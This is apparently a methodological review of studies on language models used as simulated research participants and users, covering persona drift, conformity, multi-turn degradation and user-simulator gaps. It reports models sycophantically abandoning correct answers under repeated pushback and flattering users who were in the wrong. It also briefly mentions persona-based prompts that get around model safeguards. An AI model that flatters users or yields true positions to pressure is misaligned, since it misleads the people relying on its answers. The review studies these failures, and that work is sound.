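Drift that depends on the topic can distort a comparison between two groups. Suppose a researcher interviews half of her simulated participants about a bereavement and half about their household budget, then asks all of them to divide some money. If the first group is more generous, the model may be reproducing the effect grief has on people, or the topic may have moved the model away from its default state. That shift is a rival explanation if she is using the model to learn about people, but part of the result if she is studying the model itself.

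The axis captures only part of a model's state. Together, all the differences between characters the researchers mapped accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' internal numbers during ordinary chats, so a model could change in ways the axis doesn't measure.

### Where do conversations between models end up?

When two language models talk to each other, each one's replies become the other's input, and small habits can grow. Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. Each pair was either two copies of one model or two different models. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic to separate how the models talked from what they talked about.

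Conversations between copies of the same model began in much the same place for every model, but each model's conversations ended in a different region. The distance from each model's endpoints to the nearest other model's endpoints was 1.5 to 4.1 times the spread of its own. The same pattern appeared when the copies had no sides to defend. Claude Haiku tended to comment on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 was the most combative and agreed least.

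Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 gives a more extreme example. More than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbols, a state Anthropic called "spiritual bliss".

When two different models talked, each usually moved towards where its partner ends up when talking to a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping measure this shift as a fraction of the distance between the two models' usual endpoints, where 0 means that a model finished at its own and 1 means that it finished level with its partner's. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. The endpoints also moved in directions unrelated to the partner's usual behaviour, so a pair's conversation is not just a blend of two styles. Some models also softened or reversed the opinions they were assigned.

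These recurring end states are a problem for simulated societies, which often use copies of one model as the whole population. If thirty simulated citizens grow more conciliatory over twenty rounds, the cause may be the situation the researcher set up or the end state that model's conversations tend to reach. Running the simulation with a second model, or having the citizens discuss an unrelated topic, would help separate the two causes. However, the end states may reflect phrasing more than substance, because the 384 numbers don't distinguish between them.

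### When a task arrives in pieces

Long conversations can also make a model worse at its task, even when it has no persona to maintain. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) took single-message tasks from existing tests, split each into smaller pieces of information, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn.

Performance fell, and the paper distinguishes lost aptitude from increased unreliability. Suppose a model scores 90 whenever it gets the whole task at once. If it scores 70 every time the task arrives in pieces, it has lost aptitude. If it scores 90 in half of the runs and 50 in the other half, its average is also 70, but it can still do the task and has become unreliable. All the models in the study, including the most capable ones, were very unreliable when the task arrived over several turns. When a model went wrong early on, it did not recover.

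A loss of aptitude shifts the average result, while unreliability makes results vary more between runs. In the invented example, the researcher would see this wide variation by repeating the split task, but a single run could make the model look either excellent or poor. Long conversations therefore need more repetitions than single questions. The treatments should also deliver their information in the same number of turns. Otherwise, a difference between the groups may come from how the information was delivered rather than from its content.

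The paper dates from May 2025, and newer models may do better when a task is given in pieces, so its results don't measure how current models perform. They are still a reason to test a model before using it in a long experiment.

### How much can researchers reduce drift?

In conversations between two models, a model can lose track of its identity because the software mislabels messages, a problem that is easily fixed. Chat models expect each earlier message to be labelled as coming from either the user or the assistant. If the program gives both models the same labelled transcript, one of them receives its own words as if its partner had written them. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban (2026) recorded who wrote each message and relabelled the history before every reply, so that each model received its own messages as its own. With the ordinary history, human judges found "echoing", in which a participant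 takes over its partner's role, in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models, but they found none with the relabelled history.

Relabelling had a smaller effect on persona drift. Luo and Laban asked the simulated participants about their concerns, emotions and motives at intervals and measured how far the answers had moved from their initial ones. Relabelling reduced this drift in most comparisons, but the effects ranged from moderate to very small, and it made no reliable difference to DeepSeek's answers about motives.

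Another remedy is to remind the model of its persona. Leins and colleagues tested this in 1,200 conversations with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played students with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who told a friend about their school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, 14 of them from the student. After every four messages, four language models rated the student's symptoms in those four messages alone, on a scale from 0 to 54.

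Some students received the full persona again, and others received a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. These messages came either at three fixed points or whenever the ratings had moved too far from their starting value. In another condition, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones, item by item, and wrote an instruction about the behaviour that had changed.

| Correction | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the rate of later decline |
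|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Instruction about specific behaviour, after detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Without correction, the students lost almost three quarters of their visible symptoms, so drift is still a problem in models from 2026. Every correction slowed the decline, but none stopped it. Correcting only when drift was detected was not consistently better than correcting on a fixed schedule. The short reminders worked for the strong persona but had no statistically significant effect on the moderate one.

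The percentages cover only the decline after the second rating, because no correction came before then. Uncorrected ratings fell 8 points by the second rating and another 12 over the last five stretches, or about 2.4 points per stretch. Even the students who received specific instructions ended nearly 8 points below where they began, mostly because of the early decline. Researchers may therefore benefit from correcting a participant earlier than this study did.

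The 87% also calls for caution because the instructions came from the same list of symptoms that the judges used to measure success. The model may have learned to display those symptoms without becoming a more convincing student. The target was also the student's own first ratings, so if the model had played the persona badly from the start, the corrections would have preserved the bad performance.

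Still, specific instructions worked much better than repeating the whole persona, which suggests that the description's fading influence is only part of the problem. Even with the description in its context, a model may fail to infer what a distractible student would say about a particular lesson.

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can also retrain it. Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, trained three open models on transcripts of real court hearings, school board meetings and council sessions, so that the models could imitate the people who spoke in them. They then simulated long meetings and had a program guess which person each statement was meant to come from. Persona consistency was the change in the program's accuracy between the first and last tenth of a meeting:

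| Model | Change without training | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −18 points | −5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −10 points | +10 points |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | −4 points | −9 points |

Training made GPT-OSS more stable. The Qwen participants became easier to recognise instead of harder, but they changed just as much. LLaMA was already fairly stable and became slightly less so. These estimates are uncertain because they come from only three kinds of meeting. Training more clearly improved how closely all three models resembled their targets overall, raising the program's accuracy from 15–20% to 23–31%.

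Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for staying in character over a whole conversation, not just for one good reply. Leins and colleagues cite Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), who reduced inconsistency by more than 55% this way. That figure isn't comparable with the 87% for specific instructions, because the two studies measured different things.

If the subject is the model's default character, researchers can limit how far the model drifts from it. Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the Assistant Axis. Whenever the model's internal activations fall below it, the program adds just enough of the axis to bring them back to the minimum. This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safeguards, without making the models worse at standard tests. The same method would probably make a model worse at simulating a participant,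 since it pulls the model back towards the assistant and away from the person it is supposed to play.

### When the correction becomes part of the treatment

A correction adds a message to the model's context, which can change the result the researcher wants to measure. Suppose she wants to know whether a planning exercise makes distractible simulated students better organised. Half of them do the exercise and the others chat about lunch, while a second model monitors them for drift.

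If the exercise works, the students who did it show fewer signs of distraction. The monitoring model can't tell this improvement from drift, so it instructs them to become distracted again. The two groups then end with similar scores, and the researcher concludes that the exercise is useless. The monitor would also suppress the effect of a treatment that made students more distracted.

The groups would also receive different numbers of corrections, which breaks the rule that treatments should differ in only one respect. Comparing only students who received the same number wouldn't solve this, because the number is partly a result of the treatment. If a student did the exercise and needed no correction, the exercise may have had no effect on that student.

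A fixed schedule gives both groups the same corrections, but the timing of the measurement still matters. In the experiment by Leins and colleagues, students on a fixed schedule gained 0.8 points on average over stretches in which they received the full persona again, and lost 5.2 over stretches in which they didn't. The steep early decline accounts for part of that loss. Even so, measured distraction will tend to be higher just after a correction than several messages later. Researchers should fix the schedule and the moment of measurement in advance and keep both the same in every group.

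Deleting a correction after the model has replied doesn't remove its influence. Leins and colleagues inserted each correction for one reply only and left it out of the stored conversation, but the reply it shaped stayed in the context, and all later replies built on it. A transcript without the corrections would be missing part of what produced the behaviour, so researchers should publish them along with the conversation.

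The researcher can test whether corrections have changed the result by randomly assigning them as well and comparing the treatment's effect with and without them, as Mummolo and Peterson did with disclosed hypotheses. If the exercise lowers distraction by 6 points without corrections and by 2 points with them, the corrections have removed two thirds of the effect. The 6-point estimate isn't necessarily right either, because the uncorrected students were drifting and the exercise may have sped up a decline already under way. If the two effects are about the same, the researcher has some evidence that neither drift nor the corrections produced her finding. She can also avoid having to choose whether to use corrections by keeping the sessions short, if the effect she is studying doesn't need a long conversation to develop.

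## Do models become more compliant as a conversation grows?

Over a conversation, a model may drift in how much it defers to the other party, as well as in the character it plays. Suppose a simulated participant agrees with a proposal more readily at message 40 than at message 2, regardless of what the messages in between were about. A researcher who measures its support for the proposal before and after a treatment would record an increase even if the treatment did nothing.

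Changes in compliance depend on the model and on what the conversation contains. Some models become more agreeable after a long conversation, some don't change, and at least one can become more critical.

### What two weeks of conversation change

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions. Each student had one continuous conversation, which averaged 90 queries and 34,416 tokens (words or fragments of words). The researchers then asked several models new questions, with and without these conversations in the context.

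They distinguish two forms of sycophancy. In agreement sycophancy, a model excessively mirrors the user's positive self-image, through replies that are too agreeable or flattering. In perspective sycophancy, it excessively mirrors the user's viewpoint. It can do this without agreeing with anything, for example by explaining a policy to a conservative user the way a conservative would.

To measure agreement, the researchers took ten conflicts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues had used, again choosing only those in which the community had judged the poster to be wrong. They rewrote each one so that any student could have sent it, and ended it with a question such as "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its classifications matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5%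 of 300 sampled replies.

Besides the real conversations, the researchers tried two other kinds of context. A memory profile was a model's summary of the student's personality, based on the conversation and at most 20 sentences long. A synthetic context was a series of unrelated exchanges generated by ChatGPT, as long as the student's conversation but with nothing about the student. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies without context and the change, in percentage points, with each kind of context. Changes in brackets are not statistically significant.

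| Model | No context | Synthetic context | Real conversation | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | (−0.6) | (+2.1) | +32.7 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | (+4.9) | (+2.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | (−6.3) |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose the most, from 30% to about 75%. Jain and colleagues write this change as "+45%", but it is 45 percentage points. GPT 5.1's rate did not change reliably with either kind of information about the user, and Claude Sonnet 4's changed only with the profile. The last two columns strictly describe the regression's reference group, students who were neither men nor liberals, but the differences between groups were not significant.

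In three of the five models, by far the largest rise came with the shortest context, so length alone can't explain these results. The profile also came with an instruction to answer based on the user's personality traits, which the models may have been following. A few sentences about the person asking, or a request to adapt to that person, may harm an experiment more than a hundred neutral survey questions.

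Length can matter too. Llama 4 Scout cleared the user 15 percentage points more often after synthetic contexts, which came from no real user. Its figures are less reliable than the other models' because it produced gibberish with many contexts, and the researchers had to exclude 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of the real ones.

A rise after unrelated text is also hard to describe as deference to a particular person. Every user was in the wrong, as in Cheng and colleagues' test, so the model may just have become more lenient or worse at judging conflicts. The real conversations also contained replies from GPT 4.1 Mini, which was the most sycophantic of the five models when tested without context. The other models may have treated those replies as their own and imitated them.

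To measure perspective sycophancy, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain a possible policy on each of ten political topics. The students rated how closely each explanation reflected their views, on a scale from 1 to 4. On average, including the conversation in the context did not significantly change the ratings. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it had made no inference. A long conversation therefore leads to this mirroring only if it reveals the user's views. A researcher can prevent the mirroring by keeping her opinions out of the interview.

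### How many turns does a model hold its position?

Unlike Jain and colleagues, whose users did not argue with the model, other researchers test what happens when the user keeps disagreeing. In an early experiment from *Are You Sure?* (2023), a simulated user challenges the model's first answer once. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that asking only "Are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

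*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) extended the pressure to five turns and tested 17 models on a benchmark called SYCON Bench. In its debate setting, the prompt assigns the model a position, and the user replies four times with the same sentence of disagreement, giving no argument. The main score is the average turn at which the model first gives way, up to a maximum of about five. GPT-4o scored 4.67 in the debates, but only 2.92 when it had to correct a false assumption in the user's question and 1.23 when it had to challenge a stereotype. Besides the topic, the last two settings differed from the debates in that the user also appealed to personal experience and the model had not been told which position to defend.

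Five turns are too few to show whether a model will eventually give in. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models for up to 25 turns. A second language model played a confident, mistaken user who was never persuaded and had to make a new argument every turn. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal, held firm for several turns and gave in at turn 12. The study counted a model as having given in only when it asserted the false belief in its own voice, without conditions. The table shows the results for 100 questions that contained a false assumption.

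| Model | Gave way by turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 | Average turn (25 if it never gave way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 14.7 |

These rates include the 2 to 8 questions that each model got wrong from the start. On 100 questions that assumed a stereotype, the models took longer to give in. By turn 25, GPT-5.6 Terra had given in on 20% and Gemini on 62%. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a test subject and the judge, which may have affected its own results, although a human annotator agreed with 88% of the verdicts checked.

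The number of turns a model resists depends on how the user applies pressure, so a figure such as "11 turns" describes a model paired with a particular user. By turn 5, the fixed script from SYCON Bench had succeeded against DeepSeek on 20% of the false assumptions, while the adaptive user had succeeded on 50%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* makes a related criticism of the older tests, which each fix the number of turns and the wording of the pushback.

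Most of these failures look like compliance rather than forgetting. Tang and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning, where available, from the moment they gave in. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and type of question.

### Does each challenge work better than the last?

The rising percentages in the table don't show that models become more compliant as a conversation grows. A conversation ends when the model yields, so the cumulative percentage can't fall as challenges are added. A model with a constant 5% chance of yielding to each challenge would have yielded in 19% of conversations after 4 challenges and in 71% after 24 (1 − 0.95^24).

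A model is becoming more compliant if it gives up a growing share of its remaining correct answers in each stretch of the conversation. Tang and colleagues' totals allow a rough calculation of this share. During turns 2 to 5, Claude Sonnet 5 gave up 40% of the answers it had first got right. In the next four stretches of five turns, it gave up 34%, 21%, 7% and 7% of those that were left. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 23%, 27%, 15%, 11% and 17%. Only Gemini became clearly more compliant, giving up 48% in the first stretch and 86% of the remainder in the second.

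In most of these models, later challenges were no more effective than early ones. The models' resistance may still have changed, because the positions that survive ten challenges are probably the ones the model was surest of. The user's arguments also changed from turn to turn and may have become weaker. A cleaner test would be to challenge the same answer in the same way, either immediately or after twenty neutral messages. If the model yields more often after the delay, the conversation itself has made it more compliant.

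A score based on changes of position can also count justified changes of mind against a model. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) applied SYCON Bench's scoring to 55 conversations in which the user presented valid new evidence partway through. The scoring recorded a change of position in 25 of them. In 14 of those 25, the paper's own judge, which reads the whole conversation, found nothing wrong with the model's replies. The distinction between justified and unjustified changes matters for experiments on persuasion, where a participant should respond to good evidence.

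Pulipaka and colleagues also consider 25 turns of cross-examination unrealistic. In their test, a simulated user sends five messages about an everyday problem and pushes back less persistently. Eight current models still failed in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of the conversations designed to provoke sycophancy, and 94% of the failures came after the first reply. If failures were spread evenly over the five replies, 80% would come after the first, so the 94% is less striking than it sounds.

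Telling the model to put accuracy first reduced GPT-6 Astra's failure rate from 27% to 3% and Gemini's from 64% to 7%. But the same instruction made models ignore or dismiss what users had said about their feelings. On a separate set of conversations designed to test for this, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Giving such an instruction to a simulated participant would change its personality as well as its compliance.

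### When several agents disagree with the model

In a simulated society, pressure can come from a group. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested 11 models on multiple-choice questions, with six other agents answering before the model did. The researchers scripted the six agents' answers. Their conformity rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly alone but incorrectly in the group:

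conformity rate = (right alone and wrong in the group) / (right alone)

Llama 3 70B's rate was 14.7% when the six agents gave the same wrong answer with no earlier discussion. When the agents first answered other questions correctly and then gave the same wrong answer, the rate was 33.9% after one round of correct answers and 44.4% after five. A shared history also raised GPT-4o's rate, from 24.4% to 37.9%, but lowered Gemma 2 27B's from 39.7% to 28.4%.

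Weng and colleagues conclude that longer interaction leads to more conformity. But their design also gives the model a good reason to conform, because agents who have been right five times are more credible than strangers. A reversed condition, in which the agents were wrong in the earlier rounds and right at the end, supports this reading. Llama 3 70B rejected the correct answer, which it had given when alone, on 62.3% of questions after one round and 69.9% after five. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity too, but the model was moving away from the group. A longer history increased the model's trust in agents who had been right and its distrust of agents who had been wrong.

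The size of the majority had a larger effect than the number of rounds. In the reversed condition, cutting the united group from six agents to three lowered Llama's rate from 69.9% to 32.6%. One dissenter greatly reduces conformity in people, but it made Qwen2-72B follow the wrong majority more often (39.9% instead of about 30%). All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones. But they show that a simulated group's size and history can each change the result, so researchers should vary them separately.

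### Yielding to a partner or returning to a default

In simulated debates, agents often abandon the opinions their prompts assign. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) describes three-way discussions between a Republican, a Democrat and a "default" agent with no assigned politics. The researchers repeatedly asked each agent to rate its attitude from 0 to 10. The default agent kept its position, while the two partisans gradually moved towards it. When the default agent leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side moved the most.

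*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) shows a similar pattern in a climate change debate between agents running on Llama 3.2. The Republican agent gradually moved toward the neutral agent's position, while the other two agents hardly changed theirs.

This movement has two possible causes. The Republican may be yielding to its partners, as a compliant model would. Or it may be losing its assigned opinion and returning to the view the model expresses without a persona, which is a form of persona drift. In the climate debate, both causes would produce the same movement, because the partners' views and the model's default view lie in the same direction.

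The 2024 study has some evidence for the second cause. The partisans moved towards the model's default view whether or not the default agent took part, so that agent's arguments can't have been the only reason. The unequal movement also suggests the second cause, since two equally compliant partisans should meet halfway between their starting positions. However, the partisans may not be equally compliant, because the model could play a Democrat more stubbornly than a Republican.

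To tell the causes apart, the researcher needs the assigned opinion to lie between the model's default opinion and its partner's. Suppose a model without a persona rates a carbon tax at 4 out of 10, and the prompt assigns it a 7. If its partner argues for 10, the model's rating will rise if it yields to the partner and fall if it returns to its default.

Both may happen at once, and a second partner then lets the researcher estimate each. In a simple model, the final rating is a weighted average:

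final rating = (1 − a − b) × assigned + a × partner + b × default

In this equation, a measures how much the participant yields to the partner, and b measures how much it returns to its default. Suppose the participant ends at 6.7 with the partner who argues for 10, and at 4.0 with the one who argues for 1. The partners' views differ by 9 points and the final ratings differ by 2.7. Nothing else differs, so a is 2.7 / 9 = 0.3. Substituting this value and either final rating into the equation gives b = 0.4. A researcher who used only the second partner would have seen the rating fall from 7 to 4 and could have attributed the whole fall to persuasion.

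The calculation assumes that the two partners argue equally well and that a model shifts toward a partner's opinion in proportion to how far away that opinion is. Using several partner positions would test the second assumption. The researcher should also measure the model's default view, the one it expresses without a persona, after a conversation of the same length, because that view may shift too.

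### An untreated conversation of equal length

The same idea corrects a before-and-after experiment. A researcher might want to know whether taking another person's perspective increases support for a new tram line. She asks 1,000 simulated participants, in separate sessions, "Should the city build the tram line?" Over the next 20 messages, each participant imagines the day of a neighbour who can't drive. She then repeats the question, and the share who say yes rises from 40% to 58%.

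Part of the 18-point rise might have occurred without the exercise, since any friendly conversation may make the model more likely to answer yes. She therefore runs another 1,000 sessions in which the 20 messages are about a neighbour redecorating his kitchen and don't mention transport.

| Conversation between the two questions | Yes, before | Yes, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour who can't drive | 40% | 58% | +18 points |
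| The neighbour who is redecorating | 40% | 52% | +12 points |

The estimated effect of the exercise is 18 − 12 = 6 points. The other 12 points came from having a conversation at all. To check whether they reflect growing acquiescence, she can ask half the participants whether the city should drop the tram line, and see if agreement with that rises too.

Language models allow a closer comparison than people do. The researcher can save a session after the first answer and continue it twice, once with each conversation, so that both copies have exactly the same past. Because replies are partly random, she still needs many sessions.

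The untreated conversation should match the treated one in number of turns, length, tone, and how much it reveals about the user. Tone matters because emotional topics affect a model's default character, and Jain and colleagues' memory profiles show why information about the user matters. If the conversations are poorly matched, the estimate will also reflect these differences.

Jain and colleagues compared students' real conversations with synthetic text of the same length, and their results show that correcting for length can also increase an estimate. Compared with no context, the real conversations raised GPT 5.1's rate of sycophantic replies by 4.9 points, which was not a significant difference, while the synthetic text lowered it by 8.8 points. The rate was therefore about 14 points higher with the real conversations than with the synthetic text. That figure is a rough estimate because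 the real conversations also differed from the synthetic text in topic and coherence.

The control removes only the effects that both conversations share. In the tram experiment, a participant who spends 20 messages discussing a neighbour without a car may guess what the researcher hopes to hear, while one who discusses a kitchen will not. The remaining 6 points can therefore still include a demand effect. To bound this effect, the researcher would have to state opposite expectations within each group, as in the charity experiment.

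## What happens when models play the users or customers in an experiment?

In most experiments with LLM subjects, researchers can't tell how much compliance distorts the result, because nobody knows what a person would have said in the same conversation. User simulators play the human side in tests of other AI systems, so researchers can give a person and a simulator the same task, have each talk to the same system, and compare the outcomes.

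### How a user simulator works

Two teams made this comparison in 2026 with τ-bench, a popular test for AI agents that handle customer service for an online shop and an airline. Each task gives the simulator a goal and some facts. One customer, for example, wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent doesn't see these instructions, but it has the company's rules and the tools to look up and change orders. The two models write to each other until the simulator ends the conversation. A program then checks whether the company's database is in the correct state.

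Researchers can give the simulator a persona, such as an impatient customer, and ask it to rate the agent afterwards. The score always depends on both sides of the conversation, so even an excellent agent fails if the customer never mentions the thermostat.

### Why agents do better with simulated customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. When 31 language models played the customer instead, the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose ones, in up to 77.8% of conversations.

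In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer typed only a name and postcode, had to try again after an authentication error, and wasn't sure which order it was, so the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, specified which item to return and how to refund it, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent brought up a reservation that didn't match the trip. The person bluntly repeated that it was the wrong one, while GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add three bags to it anyway.

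These examples fit the overall figures. People wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode". The agent doesn't have to ask for details if the customer gives them all at once, or correct its mistakes if the customer accepts them.

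The study didn't vary these habits one at a time, so it can't show how much each contributes. The evidence is weakest for the lack of frustration. On 50 of the tasks, people and GPT-5-mini both used emotional words in 1.3% of their messages, perhaps because the people were only pretending to need a refund and had little to be upset about.

Part of the gap may also come from people's own mistakes. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. A real customer would know what she wanted, but a participant may misread the instructions and request the wrong exchange, which the program counts against the agent. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which a language model judged that the participant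 had played the role well enough, which probably removed some of these mistakes.

The automatic score also differs from what customers think. When the program scored a conversation as a failure, participants still judged it successful 70.6% of the time. Asking simulated customers instead doesn't solve this problem, because they are too generous. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were on average 1.11 steps above people's on a three-step scale.

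### Which customers does the simulator resemble?

Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shop tasks. GPT-4o played both the agent and the simulated customer. Politeness markers such as "please" and "thank you" appeared in 39.2% of the simulated customer's messages and 19.9% of the participants' messages. The simulated customer also asked questions roughly twice as often as the participants did.

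The researchers first ran the tasks five times with simulated customers and chose three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%. They then measured the mismatch with people as a weighted average over these levels of difficulty:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success with peopleᵢ − success with the simulatorᵢ|

Here wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at level i. The agent's average success rate with the simulator was 50.0%. The table shows the results for participants aged 18 to 34.

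| Participants | Agent's success with people | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

For the first group, the average success rate was almost the same as with the simulator, but the calibration error was 13 points. The simulator made some tasks look too easy and others too hard, and these errors cancelled out in the average. A simulator that reproduces the overall success rate may therefore still be wrong about which tasks an agent can handle.

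The gap between the two American groups was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

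Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with American participants. Some of this difference is probably an artefact of how they chose the tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 31% fails five times in a row about 16% of the time, so the agent probably failed some of these tasks through bad luck. Bad luck can't explain the opposite error on tasks of moderate difficulty, where the agent succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator and 39.0% with people.

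### When customers can decide not to buy

The participants in both studies were playing assigned roles. Someone told to return an air purifier can't decide it isn't worth the trouble, but real customers often lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) therefore used 2,790 real chats between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents seeking a partner for an adult child, and 793 of the chats ended in a payment.

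Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points each, gave a language model the chat so far and the customer's profile, and had it write the next message. A second model rated this message and the customer's real one as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding to buy (4). Because both messages followed the same conversation, earlier differences between the simulator and the customer couldn't build up.

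The simulator's messages were on average 0.09 steps too keen for customers who later paid and 0.40 steps too keen for those who didn't. The non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but 13.5% of the simulated ones, and they considered the offer in 21.9% of the real messages but 40.1% of the simulated ones. In one case, the parent wrote "Busy" and the simulator asked about the price. The simulator did not overstate how often customers decided to buy, which was in 4.3% of both real and simulated messages.

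Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, impatient or evasive. Its messages were now only 0.10 steps too keen when it played non-buyers, but 0.19 steps too reluctant when it played buyers. Chen concludes that the instruction moved the error from one group to the other, because the simulator still couldn't identify which customers should lose interest.

That standard is too strict, because the simulator has only the chat so far, which doesn't determine who will buy. Suppose that, at some point in the chat, half of the customers will go on to buy, and 80% of them write an interested message next, compared with 40% of the others. The best the simulator can do is write an interested message 60% of the time. This rate matches the customers as a whole, but it is 20 points too high for non-buyers and 20 points too low for buyers.

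The instructed simulator's errors fit this pattern. They average about 0.02 steps when weighted by the actual shares of buyers and non-buyers, compared with 0.31 for the original prompt, so the instruction may have fixed more than Chen credits it with. But the study can't show whether simulated customers leave as often as real ones, because it compared messages only at points where the real customer had replied.

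Other records of real behaviour also show that simulated users are too enthusiastic. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, had models predict what 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou would do next, based on their past activity. Real users took positive actions, such as liking a video or buying a product, less than 10% of the time, but the models predicted these actions far more often. The simulated users were also too alike. The ratio of variation within one person's behaviour to variation between people was 0.29 for real users and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones. The task is hard for people too. Human annotators who saw the same records scored 56.1 out of 100 overall, and the best model scored 44.6.

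### Do simulated users react to what the assistant says?

A simulator can object too often or too rarely in general, and it can fail to change its behaviour when the assistant's behaviour changes. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) separates these two errors. The study used WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and selected replies in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. Simulators then wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether that message disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on the user's position.

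In the table, the level is the average of the two rates, and the sensitivity is the difference between them.

| Who replied | Pushback after a challenge | After an endorsement | Level | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% | 14.4% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 0.0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% | 29.7% | 8.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% | 41.5% | 17.0 points |
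| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% | 33.5% | 19.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 10.3% | 6.4 points |

The Claude figures are less certain because they come from only about 200 conversations, but they show that the two errors are separate. Claude Opus 5.5 objected far too often but reacted strongly to a challenge, while GPT-6 Luna's rate of objecting was closer to the human level and it didn't react to a challenge at all.

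Sensitivity matters most when researchers compare two assistants. If a simulator objects 10 percentage points too often to both assistants, the excess cancels out. But a simulator that objects equally often to a blunt assistant and a flattering one will show no difference between them, even though real users would respond to the two differently.

How insensitive Luna appears depends partly on what counts as an objection. After 21.2% of challenges, it wrote that the assistant had misread the request ("I meant ..."), which Huang didn't count as an objection. If 30% to 50% of these messages were disguised objections, Luna's sensitivity would be 5 to 8 points below that of real users, instead of 12. If all of them were, there would be no gap.

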